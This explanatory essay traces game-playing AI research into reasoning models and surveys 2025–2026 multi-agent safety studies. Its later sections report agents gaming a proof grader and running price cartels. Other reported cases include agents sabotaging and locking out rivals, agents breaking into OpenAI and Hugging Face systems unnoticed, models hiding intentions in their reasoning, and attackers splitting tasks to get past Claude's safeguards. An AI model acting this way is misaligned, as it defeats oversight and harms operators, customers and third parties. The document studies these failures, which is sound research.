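Brown started working on poker as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2015 the university challenged four professionals to 80,000 hands, with $120,000 in prize money. Its program, Claudico, lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, according to Brown's lecture slides for Stanford CS224R (2026). The big blind is a compulsory bet that players use as a unit. Claudico mostly looked up its moves in a strategy computed before the match.

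Chess programs look ahead from the current position. That doesn't work directly in poker, because the right play in one position can depend on what the players could have done elsewhere. Brown and his supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm, explained this in 2017 with a coin game. The first player sees a coin toss and may sell the coin, gaining ½ if it landed heads and losing ½ if it landed tails. Otherwise the second player, who hasn't seen the coin, guesses how it landed. The first player loses 1 if the guess is right and gains 1 if it is wrong.

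A program that considered only the guess would treat the coin as fair and guess heads half the time. The first player could then gain an average of ¼ per game by selling every head for ½ and letting the second player guess on every tail, which averages 0. The second player should guess heads only a quarter of the time. The first player then averages ½ on heads and −½ on tails by asking for a guess, the same as from selling, and the game breaks even. If the two selling prices were swapped, the second player should guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the rules and payoffs of the guess would be the same.

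Libratus, the next program by Brown and Sandholm, allowed for this. It was wholly university work:

1. Before the match, a version of CFR computed a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint.
2. From the third betting round on, Libratus solved the rest of the hand again in finer detail. The new strategy had to leave the opponent no better off, whatever cards they held, than the blueprint had estimated.
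3. If the opponent bet an amount that the solution didn't cover, Libratus solved the hand again with that amount included.
4. Overnight, it filled in parts of the blueprint where the opponents' bets had exposed gaps.

In January 2017, Libratus beat four top professionals by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands.

Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus followed in 2019, when Brown was at Facebook's AI lab. It played six-player poker and searched only a few moves ahead. At the edge of the search, it let each player choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint and three versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. A plan that worked only against opponents who never adapted would therefore score badly. Pluribus won about 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands with professionals, after a correction for luck. An equilibrium strategy guarantees nothing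 with six players, so Pluribus's winnings were the only evidence that it played well, but they showed that the search was useful without a guarantee.

In a 2024 TED talk, Brown said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. For language models, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 podcast interview with Brown, equates one unit of thinking with 1,000 to 10,000 units of model size, but this is the hosts' summary, with no experiment to support it.

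### A general way to think longer

Brown left Meta for OpenAI in 2023. ChatGPT answered almost at once, and Brown wanted to find out what a language model could do with more time. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, he also pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which took about 30 seconds over each move and was noticeably worse than the top human players when it had to move instantly. But AlphaGo's search method didn't work in poker, and a language model needed a way of thinking that would work on almost any subject.

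OpenAI's answer was o1, released in September 2024 and trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Hunter Lightman, another member of the team, had spent most of two and a half years trying to make models better at maths, partly with purpose-built systems. An early model trained in the new way outscored all of them. When it got stuck, it wrote that it had made a mistake and went back to try another approach. Lightman had not expected this from a system that predicts one token at a time.

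Extra thinking helps most when a right answer is easier to recognise than to find. Brown's example was Sudoku, where a person with enough time can try possibilities until one fits. More time won't help someone name the capital of Bhutan if they don't know it. The model also needs some ability to begin with. Brown told Latent Space that the same training would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019.

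o1 inherited the poker programs' use of computation at the moment of decision, usually called test-time compute, but not their algorithms. It has no blueprint, no game tree and no opponent whose possible gains limit its choices. Much of its approach came from outside the poker work. By 2022, researchers had found that models reason better when a prompt asks them to write out their steps. According to Latent Space's hosts, OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever had explored test-time compute in 2021 in a project called GPT-Zero, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. Brown recalled that he had expected the problem to take a long time and that Sutskever had thought it might not be that hard.

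OpenAI's reasoning models are still the strongest case for game research having advanced frontier AI. Game researchers had measured how much thinking time improved play, and one of them joined OpenAI to act on the results. OpenAI would quite possibly have built a reasoning model anyway, though nobody can say how much later.

### Why self-play did not carry over

AlphaGo learned first from human games and then used search to play better. Its successor AlphaZero went far beyond human play by training against itself. Language models have been through the first two stages, but Brown explained to Latent Space why self-play isn't the obvious next step for them. Self-play leads to an equilibrium strategy, which is a sensible goal in two-player zero-sum games. In other settings, he said, such a defensive strategy is no longer useful, and the same kind of self-play in a subject like maths would produce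 "really weird behavior".

Suppose one copy of a model sets maths problems, another tries to solve them, and the setter wins whenever the solver fails. This game is zero-sum, so it has an equilibrium. But the setter can win by asking for the product of two enormous numbers, which teaches neither copy any interesting maths. If the setter earned points for problems that the solver got right, it would set trivial ones. Someone still has to decide what makes a problem worth setting, because the equilibrium doesn't determine that.

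Brown has also given up his long-held view that an AI system needs a separate model of each of the other players, like those Cicero used. He now expects language models to develop an understanding of other agents' motives on their own as they get larger.

He also called the multi-agent team's name a misnomer, because the team works on longer thinking in general. Its interest in groups comes from an analogy with civilisation. People today have the same brains as cave dwellers, but they can build semiconductors because billions of people have cooperated and competed over thousands of years. Brown thinks today's AI systems are like the cave dwellers, and that a large enough society of them could go just as far beyond what one can do alone. The analogy doesn't prove this, and it includes no rule for dividing rewards among the agents.

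### The Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by solving five of the six problems. The core team was Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Brown. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown said Wei had done most of the work. Wei had also worked on Cicero.

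The model was general-purpose, unlike Cicero. Brown said that he and Wei had spent years on game programs that could do only one thing, which no longer seemed a good use of time because AI was advancing so fast. The new model reasoned for around a hundred minutes, compared with seconds for the reasoning models of a year earlier, and had learned from tasks whose answers a program can't easily check. It also ran computation in parallel using a multi-agent method, which the team declined to describe. Three former medallists graded each proof and agreed on every one.

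On the sixth problem, the model used a lot of computation and then reported that it had no answer. Mathematicians had complained to Brown that earlier models produced convincing but wrong proofs instead, so the new model was more reliable as well as more skilled.

Wei was asked whether the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes, might be next. Wei said they were "still very far away".

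### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI solved one of them 14 months later. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, when a smooth force acts on the fluid, and explains how the agents found it:

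1. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to prove the opposite.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in some 50 hours.
3. The researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution.
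4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in the proof language Lean.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent one another 2.7 million messages. If 10,000 agents shared the work equally, each wrote 13 million tokens, and a single agent working at the same speed would have needed a century to do all of it. OpenAI executives put the cost in the millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

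Agents working in parallel save time, but Brown told Patel that a team is less efficient than one agent because no member has all the context. He added that OpenAI doesn't yet have good science on teams of this size. *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*, a Chinese report on the same interview by 许, quotes him as saying that multi-agent methods deserve at most 10 percent of the credit for Navier–Stokes and that most of the credit belongs to the model.

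OpenAI's other results support him. In May 2026 one of its models disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose model with no added system for searching through proof strategies. In October the company published 372 more results, almost all from a single agent and a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

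| Result | Agents | Time or computation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluids without viscosity | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours |
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours, 130 billion tokens |
| 372 results in October | One for almost every result | About 3 hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation each |

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each October result cost $100 to $1,000. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so the ones it solved may have been those that suited it. A fair test of teamwork would compare the same model working as a single agent and as a team, with the same number of tokens in each case. OpenAI's account of Navier–Stokes includes no such comparison.

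All the agents in that account were meant to have the same goal, and people decided which groups got which ideas. The account involves no equilibrium, auction or contract. Game theorists work on these teams, but the methods published so far look more like project management than game theory.

Other companies and customers are adopting teams of agents anyway. A team of 1,000 agents running an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). OpenAI made teams of agents a main product line at its developer conference in September 2026, according to 林 (2026) in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品*.

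### Steering a model and reading its reasoning

Brown told Latent Space that many safety researchers had liked Cicero because it was easy to control. It based its messages on a definite list of moves, so people could see what it was trying to do, and several researchers told him this might be a good way to make AI systems safe. Control was incomplete, however, because Cicero still broke promises. Reasoning models lack the separate planner these researchers liked, so people have to rely on the model's own account of its reasoning.

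When o1 appeared, Lightman said that people could read its chains of thought and see how it was thinking. By the Olympiad, Wei was calling the style of the model's proofs "a little atrocious". The team could have had ChatGPT rewrite the proofs without making them harder to check, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what its author was thinking. A rewritten chain of thought would be much less useful to someone looking for bad intentions, since the rewriting might remove the evidence. OpenAI's work on prover-verifier games had already shown that training a model only for correct answers makes its writing harder to follow.

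The latest evidence gives more reason to doubt that a model's written reasoning explains its actions. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, described a private shorthand of words such as "vantage", "watchers" and "marinade" that becomes much more common as capabilities training goes on. Schoen also cited experiments in which a single sentence of reasoning only shifted the odds of what the model did next, so one stated reason can fit several incompatible explanations. Schoen argued that these texts are now so long that neither a person nor a model summarising them can reliably work out why a model acted as it did.

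Brown is worried too. According to 许's report, he said models are getting better at controlling what appears in their reasoning and at noticing when they are being tested. If developers punish a model for writing down a bad intention, it may learn to hide the intention instead of dropping it. Brown thinks monitoring the reasoning can give developers more time to solve the underlying problem but can't replace solving it.

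According to the same report, Brown confirmed that about 1,000 agents coordinated during training without anyone noticing. Over three months they disrupted training runs and then evaluations, and finally broke into part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Brown blamed the model's values, not the use of many agents, since agents that cooperate well can pursue a wrong goal together as easily as a right one. He also said that the rate at which a model cheats or schemes in tests should be close to zero, and that 1 percent, which would be 100 agents in a team of 10,000, is not good enough.

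In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Brown (2025) presented Stephen McAleer's proposals for applying game research to safety. McAleer, who had co-written DeepMind's paper on DeepNash, argued that a light round of safety training at the end won't be enough for a model that has had a huge amount of reinforcement learning, because the model could behave well only when doing so serves its goals. He proposed training highly capable agents against each other, some to deceive and others to catch them, and making debate part of the training. This is self-play for a purpose people have chosen, but it would need a reliable way to tell which agent had deceived which.

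Test-time compute also makes ordinary safety tests less informative. A model may fail at a dangerous task when given ten minutes but succeed when its user pays for a thousand agents. In his 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown proposed that developers replace single scores with curves showing how performance rises with computation, and that their safety frameworks account for users who spend heavily.

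## Experiments on the safety of many interacting agents

OpenAI's large teams of agents had a common goal, and about a thousand of them once coordinated without anyone noticing. Ordinary safety tests would probably miss this, because they examine one model at a time. In an August 2026 commentary, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson found only two exceptions in the system cards that companies publish with new models: a set of basic tests for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which models run competing vending machine businesses.

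Since 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere have begun to study what goes wrong in groups.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In February 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey by Hammond, Chan and colleagues that divides these dangers into three kinds of failure. Miscoordination happens when agents want the same result but choose actions that don't fit together. Conflict happens when agents with partly different goals end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an example. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as in a market.

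Nine of the 44 authors were affiliated with large AI companies. Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo, Michael Dennis, Iason Gabriel, Sébastien Krier, Kate Larson and Georgios Piliouras were at Google DeepMind. Jakob Foerster was at both Meta AI and Oxford. Akbir Khan was at Anthropic, but did most of his work on the paper while at the Foundation. Nobody from OpenAI or Microsoft took part, and most of the other authors worked at universities and non-profits.

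To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for an ambulance, as American drivers do, and another to pull over to the left, as drivers in India do. Each would have passed a test among drivers who shared its rule, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

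Their examples of the other two failures came from earlier research. In one test, 15 language models managed a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake, and even the best model kept it from collapse in only 54 percent of runs. Petrol stations in Germany began to use adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. Their profit margins rose by 28 percent in places with two competitors, which suggests that the programs had learned to keep prices high.

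Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion come from the agents' goals, so more capable agents could make them worse. Agents that faithfully serve rival companies can still end up in a damaging conflict. Collusion would also undermine debate as a safety method, since a judge learns nothing from a critic who has secretly agreed to let the other side win.

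### Designing an economy for agents

DeepMind researchers expect agents to start trading with one another whether or not anyone plans for it. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, called a set of linked markets for agents a "sandbox economy". All seven, including Leibo, worked at Google DeepMind, and one was also at the University of Toronto. They classified such economies by whether someone designed them and how easily events inside them could affect the human economy. They thought that without deliberate effort, an unplanned economy would emerge with few barriers between it and the human economy. They compared the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs set off a sudden collapse in share prices.

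In one of their examples, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. Suppose it is worth 30 credits to the first person and 50 to the second, and the first person's assistant is about to book it. The second assistant could pay the first assistant 40 credits to give way, which would leave each person 10 credits better off. The first assistant could then spend the credits on something its user cares about more. But if one user started with far more credits than the other, that user could buy priority every time.

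In December 2025, four of the seven, with Krier, developed the safety argument in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025). They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, could first emerge from a network of agents, none of which has general intelligence, rather than as a single model in one company's laboratory, as most safety work assumes. To write a financial report, for example, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth assemble the report. A developer who tested each agent separately would not discover that the group could write the report.

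According to Anderson, a criminal hacking group used a similar division of labour to get past Claude's safeguards in 2025, with one agent splitting an attack into harmless-looking tasks for others.

Tomašev and colleagues proposed four layers of protection: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole system, and regulation. Their market rules use several ideas from economics:

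- Every agent has an identity that it can't forge, linked to a legal owner, so a person or company is responsible for what it does.
- An agent's record determines whether others will deal with it.
- Before a risky job, an agent pays a deposit, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or carelessly.
- Agents pay for costs they impose on others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with duplicates would pay a higher fee for each entry.
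- Automatic brakes slow or stop trading when activity looks dangerous.

The deposit deters cheating only if the overseer catches enough of it. Suppose an agent can gain $100 by cheating, keeps the money even if caught, and has a one in five chance of losing its deposit. The deposit must then be more than 100/0.2 = $500 to make cheating unprofitable on average. If the overseer catches only one cheat in a hundred, the figure rises to $10,000, which many honest agents couldn't afford. The overseer could also be manipulated, and Tomašev and colleagues noted that developers would have to protect AI judges from this.

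Safer agents might also lose business. Safety checks take time and computing power, so a careful agent may be slower and more expensive than a careless one, and customers may not be able to tell them apart. Tomašev and colleagues suggested safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more. These are proposals, and the researchers wrote that somebody would need to build and compare several designs, starting with narrow uses that are easy to control.

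### A better negotiator in a staff market

*Virtual Agent Economies* also warned that people with better assistants would get better deals. Anthropic tested this on its own employees in December 2025, a month after Microsoft released its simulated Magentic Marketplace. *Project Deal* (2026) describes the test, a week-long market for second-hand goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude interviewed 69 volunteers, each with $100 to spend, about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then did all the bargaining without consulting them again.

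The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each volunteer had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The volunteers then exchanged the goods in person.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer and seller agreed on $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling, and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

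The volunteers didn't notice the gap. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

This was a small experiment among colleagues, who had little reason to exploit each other. But it suggests a weakness in relying on reputation. If customers can't tell that they got a bad deal, others can't learn about it from their ratings. A platform would have to compare prices itself, as Anthropic did.

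### Price-fixing among sellers

In August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, published several experiments on groups of Claude agents. In one, described in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents sold the same product. They paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Economists call this a Bertrand pricing game.

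Suppose the wholesale price is $10, four sellers all charge $14, and 100 customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Each seller gets 25 customers and earns 25 × $4 = $100. A seller who drops its price to $13.99 gets all 100 customers and earns $399. The others then have a reason to go lower, so in a single round the only stable price is about $10.

Repeating the game changes this, because a seller who undercuts the others today can expect a price war tomorrow. Let π be the total profit per round at the high price, n the number of sellers, and δ how much a seller values the next round's profit compared with this round's. A seller who keeps the price high earns π/n in every round, which is worth π/[n(1 − δ)] in all. A seller who undercuts earns about π once and then nothing. Keeping the price high is therefore worthwhile if

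δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Three sellers can keep to an agreement only if each values the next round at least 67 percent as much as the current one. With eight sellers, the minimum is 88 percent, so a larger group should find it harder to keep to one.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round, one agent pointed out that they all had the same wholesale price, so a price war would only hurt everyone's margins. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication, but the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers. Anthropic counted this as collusion too.

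The evidence from the private channel is much stronger, because the agents' messages show what they were doing. Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, since perfect competition would also produce them, with everyone charging about $10. Readers would need to know how far prices stayed above cost to tell the difference, and Anthropic published no figures for this. It also didn't report whether eight sellers colluded less than three did. If the silent collusion is real, banning private messages between pricing agents would not be enough to protect customers.

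In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), researchers at Dalhousie University and the Vector Institute in Canada, found that other models are also willing to collude. They offered agents secret tools for cooperating against other players in two games, one about bluffing and the other about managing a shared resource. Even when the offer described the tools as unfair and harmful to others, ten of twelve models accepted both at least 98 percent of the time, often while acknowledging the unfairness. The researchers measured whether agents used the tools separately from whether they accepted them.

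Training can make this behaviour more or less likely. Anderson describes versions of Claude that lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8. Multi-agent tests can therefore help developers find problems in a released model's training, although the fix here meant giving up a method intended to keep Claude from being exploited.

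### Groups that ignore what one member knows

Pooling information should be easier for AI agents than avoiding collusion, because they share a goal. The Frontier Red Team tested this with "hidden profile" tasks, which psychologists first used to study people. Suppose four agents must choose between two job candidates, Ann and Ben. All four get the same three points in Ann's favour, and each also gets one point in Ben's favour that no other agent gets. Each agent has three points for Ann and one for Ben, but the combined facts favour Ben by four to three.

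Groups of four agents discussed such choices and then voted, 400 times for each model. Groups using Claude Mythos 5 picked the better option about 85 percent of the time, while the other models scored between 17 and 36 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the agents understood the evidence but failed to share it or to act on what others shared.

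In another experiment, an agent relied on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar from the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85 percent of the time, while the smaller Sonnet models fell to 62 percent. An agent that trusts others more will do better on the hidden profile task and worse with a liar, so training models to be generally more sceptical or more trusting can't fix both problems. Anthropic noted that agents so far have no equivalent of the courts, peer review and reputations that help people decide whom to believe.

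Copies of the same model also tend to make the same mistakes. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, 18 chose the same name for their code branch. In a test with a shared job queue, the agents all tried to get ahead by sending requests many times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

This similarity could in theory help agents cooperate. Hammond and colleagues discuss an argument that a player facing a near-copy in the prisoner's dilemma should cooperate, because the copy will probably make the same choice. Anthropic's agents played a repeated version of the game and could talk to each other. Their choices did match, but eventually they all defected, and their rewards fell sharply.

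### Agents with conflicting orders

The most hostile behaviour came from an experiment based on something Anthropic had seen in real use. The researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Only one could succeed, but all three would fail if they kept undoing each other's work, much like the two drivers at the junction.

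Anthropic ran a multi-agent experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged each other's work, blocked each other's access and disguised what they were doing.

With Mythos 5, 98 percent of the runs ended in a truce that all three agents accepted. Most runs with two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either never settled or ended when one agent shut out the others by force. In some other runs, all but one agent gave up. Many of the successful truces began when an agent realised that the others were following different orders and weren't enemies. The agents then cleaned up the damage, apologised and asked for a person to step in.

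The 98 percent figure describes only how the runs ended. Mythos models often locked the others out first and restored their access later. In a real company, the lockout might already have done damage by then. Anthropic concluded that more capable models aren't necessarily better at getting along, and can take forceful action more quickly.

In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute by agreeing to compare the speed of the three versions and keep the fastest. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, supported this partly because it expected to win. In its reasoning, it reminded itself not to be seen choosing a measurement that suited it. The other two agents lost and conceded. The agents had done their own mechanism design, but two of them gave up their users' instructions over a contest the users hadn't agreed to.

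### One hundred agents and 71 conjectures

Six DeepMind researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents would collaborate on mathematics. Their experiment, the company's largest published one of this kind, became a safety study by accident. Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarised the results in September 2026 in his newsletter, *Import AI 472*.

The researchers gave 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library, which automatically stored every proof that the grading program accepted. The researchers instructed the agents not to cheat and warned that any agent that tried would be caught and get no credit.

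In the first 57 minutes, the group honestly solved 37 of the problems. One agent then found a flaw in the grading program that let it pass false proofs. Other agents learned the trick from the library and from messages, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get credit for the remaining 34 problems.

| What the agents did | Share |
|---|---|
| Cheated, ignoring the rule | 9% |
| Refused at first, then cheated | 5% |
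| Refused and objected | 24% |
| Never noticed | 62% |

Of the 38 agents that knew about the cheating, 24 objected and 14 took part. The cheats still won because the rules closed each problem as soon as the grading program accepted a proof, so an honest agent could work hard on a problem and lose it to a cheat that had made far less effort. The agents that changed their minds had seen this happen and had seen that nobody punished the cheats. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* quotes one of them concluding that the warning "now appears to be a bluff".

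The objectors warned others, filed reports, refused to continue and asked the organisers to take away the cheats' credit. None of this worked or changed the incentives, because nobody read the reports during the run and the agents could not remove a false proof or penalise whoever had submitted it. In DeepMind's Diplomacy experiments, by contrast, agents could punish anyone who broke a contract, which removed nearly all the advantage of cheating.

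The researchers described the library as a commons, a shared resource that anyone can spoil. They drew on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities protect fisheries and pastures without a central authority. They proposed giving agents ways to dispute results and apply penalties that increase with repeated offences. They also argued against cutting off communication, because the library had let honest agents discover the cheating as well as spreading it.

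The pattern recurred in independent runs, according to The Next Web, but the share of agents that objected is harder to interpret. At least one agent guessed that the problems were a test of its behaviour, and some may have objected because they thought someone was watching. All 100 agents also used the same model, so agents using other models might divide differently.

Similar peer pressure has affected agents outside planned experiments. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anderson reports that one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. OpenAI believes that training agents to take orders from a coordinating agent helped make them defer to one another. None of the agents is known to have tried to report or stop the attack, whereas nearly a quarter of DeepMind's agents objected. Anderson suggests that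 the difference arose because OpenAI's agents probably found the other agents' message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Who did the work, and with what tools

Some of these researchers came from game theory, but the experiments mostly came from elsewhere.

| Work | Researchers | Ideas from game theory and economics |
|---|---|---|
| Hammond and colleagues | Academics and non-profit staff, with nine company researchers, including game theorists | Social dilemmas, bargaining, choosing between equilibria |
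| Tomašev and colleagues, on agent economies | DeepMind staff, including Leibo from its cooperation research | Auctions, trade between agents |
| Tomašev and colleagues, on AGI | DeepMind staff | Deposits, reputation, taxes on harm |
| Anthropic, staff market | Four Anthropic authors | Bargaining, random assignment of agents |
| Anthropic, August experiments | Frontier Red Team | Pricing game, repeated prisoner's dilemma |
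| DeepMind's 100 agents | Six DeepMind researchers | Ostrom's theory of the commons |

The experimenters used game theory mainly to choose situations and explain what happened in them. None of the published accounts mentions an equilibrium solver such as CFR or PSRO, although DeepMind's game theorists have spent years building them. These tools could have helped, as could NashConv, which measures how much players could gain if each changed strategy while the others kept theirs. In the pricing example above, each of the four sellers could gain $299 in a single round by undercutting the others. Measuring that gain in each round of a real run would show how strong an agreement the agents had kept.

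Anthropic's Frontier Red Team also tested the capabilities of interacting agents. It gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately. But the group used about four times as much computation, and roughly half its finds were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the cost per flaw was about the same. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, so a security team or an attacker would benefit from using both.

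Anthropic ended by calling for new work on mechanism design, since it doesn't expect smarter or better-aligned models to coordinate well automatically. DeepMind had already funded similar research.

### The 2026 funding call

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and ARIA, a British government research agency, offered up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety, with support from Google's charity, Google.org. Google DeepMind listed four priorities:

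1. Realistic test environments, such as simulated markets and workflows that involve several organisations.
2. The science of agent networks, including how group abilities emerge and how networks become unstable.
3. Stress tests of the systems that agents would use to prove their identity, build a reputation and make commitments.
4. Ways to monitor large populations of agents in use and limit the harm they do.

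The third priority covers much of what Tomašev and colleagues had proposed for markets. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists three papers that inspired the call: *Distributional AGI Safety*, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, and ARIA's own plan for letting agents make secure contracts.

Researchers could apply for up to $300,000, or for between $300,000 and $1 million, for projects lasting one or two years. The money would therefore cover at most ten of the largest projects. Companies could join a project but not lead one. Reviewers had to consider whether commercial interests were unlikely to solve the problem, which should favour research that would not happen without the grant.

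Applications closed on 8 August, and the funders planned to choose the winners in autumn 2026. They do not appear to have announced any awards by early December.

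## The argument over safety and capabilities

The organisations behind the 2026 funding call expect research on groups of agents to make those groups safer. Sceptics argue that companies mainly pay for work that improves their products, that an agent which learns to negotiate also learns to manipulate, and that laboratories would build teams of agents with or without help from safety researchers. Supporters answer that well-behaved models can still fix prices or get into damaging conflicts with one another. They also hope to make agents better at cooperating without making them equally good at deceiving.

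### Critch's ranking

Andrew Critch (2020), an AI safety researcher, scored ten research areas in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* and called the scores entirely subjective. Existential safety here means preventing AI from causing harm on the scale of human extinction. Three of the areas cover most of the companies' research on games. The examples in the last column are not Critch's.

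| Area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Examples from the companies |
|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1/10 | Training language models on people's choices |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 | Agents for Stratego, Diplomacy and social dilemmas |
| Computational social choice, including mechanism design and algorithmic game theory | 7/10 | Auctions, voting rules, market design |

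Critch expected companies to use multi-agent learning mostly to run fleets of fast-moving machines. He thought the most useful projects would teach separately trained agents to cooperate even when they compete, because that might prevent conflicts that hurt bystanders. But machines that cooperate very well with one another might also exclude people, who could gradually lose their influence. He expected preference learning mostly to help sell products and advertisements. Critch also scored how neglected each area was, and predicted that both areas would score 0/10 by 2030, meaning they would not be neglected at all. If companies will do the work anyway, a safety researcher who joins in adds little.

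Critch's score of 7 for computational social choice rests on a political argument. When the public demands that AI be fair or accountable, a company can reply that nobody knows how to build it that way. Once a method is published, the company can no longer use that excuse. The score therefore depends on what a method is for. Google's token auctions, which belong to mechanism design, give influence to advertisers rather than the public. A voting rule that turns many people's opinions into one fair statement is much closer to what Critch had in mind.

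Daniel Filan objected in the comments that many public demands are unjust or don't work. Established companies, for example, often shape regulations to keep out new competitors. A method that makes a bad rule easier to enforce would not help.

### Would aligned systems be enough?

Critch also rated alignment research low. This research aims to make an AI system do what a person or institution wants, and it usually considers one system at a time. One reason to want more than that is the number of systems. If failures are independent, each of a million AI operations must be safe with a probability of 0.55^(1/1,000,000), or about 99.99994 percent, for there to be even a 55 percent chance that they all avoid some disaster. Copies of the same model tend to fail together, which makes it more likely that no operation fails but also means that many systems may fail at once.

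Paul Christiano, who had co-written the original debate proposal, replied under Critch's essay that people could manage aligned systems with the institutions they already have. Firms and governments could use these systems, and systems that represent individuals could take part in markets and democracies. Aligned AI could also help people negotiate and draft agreements. Christiano agreed that laws and institutions would need to improve, but didn't think computer scientists were the best people to improve them.

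Critch answered that giving everyone a more powerful assistant doesn't make society healthier and might speed up its worst tendencies. He argued that AI systems should be built to fit into society, which includes being visibly fair to people other than their users. He attributed the largest share of his estimated risk of catastrophe to causes other than a system whose goals conflict with those of its users or creators.

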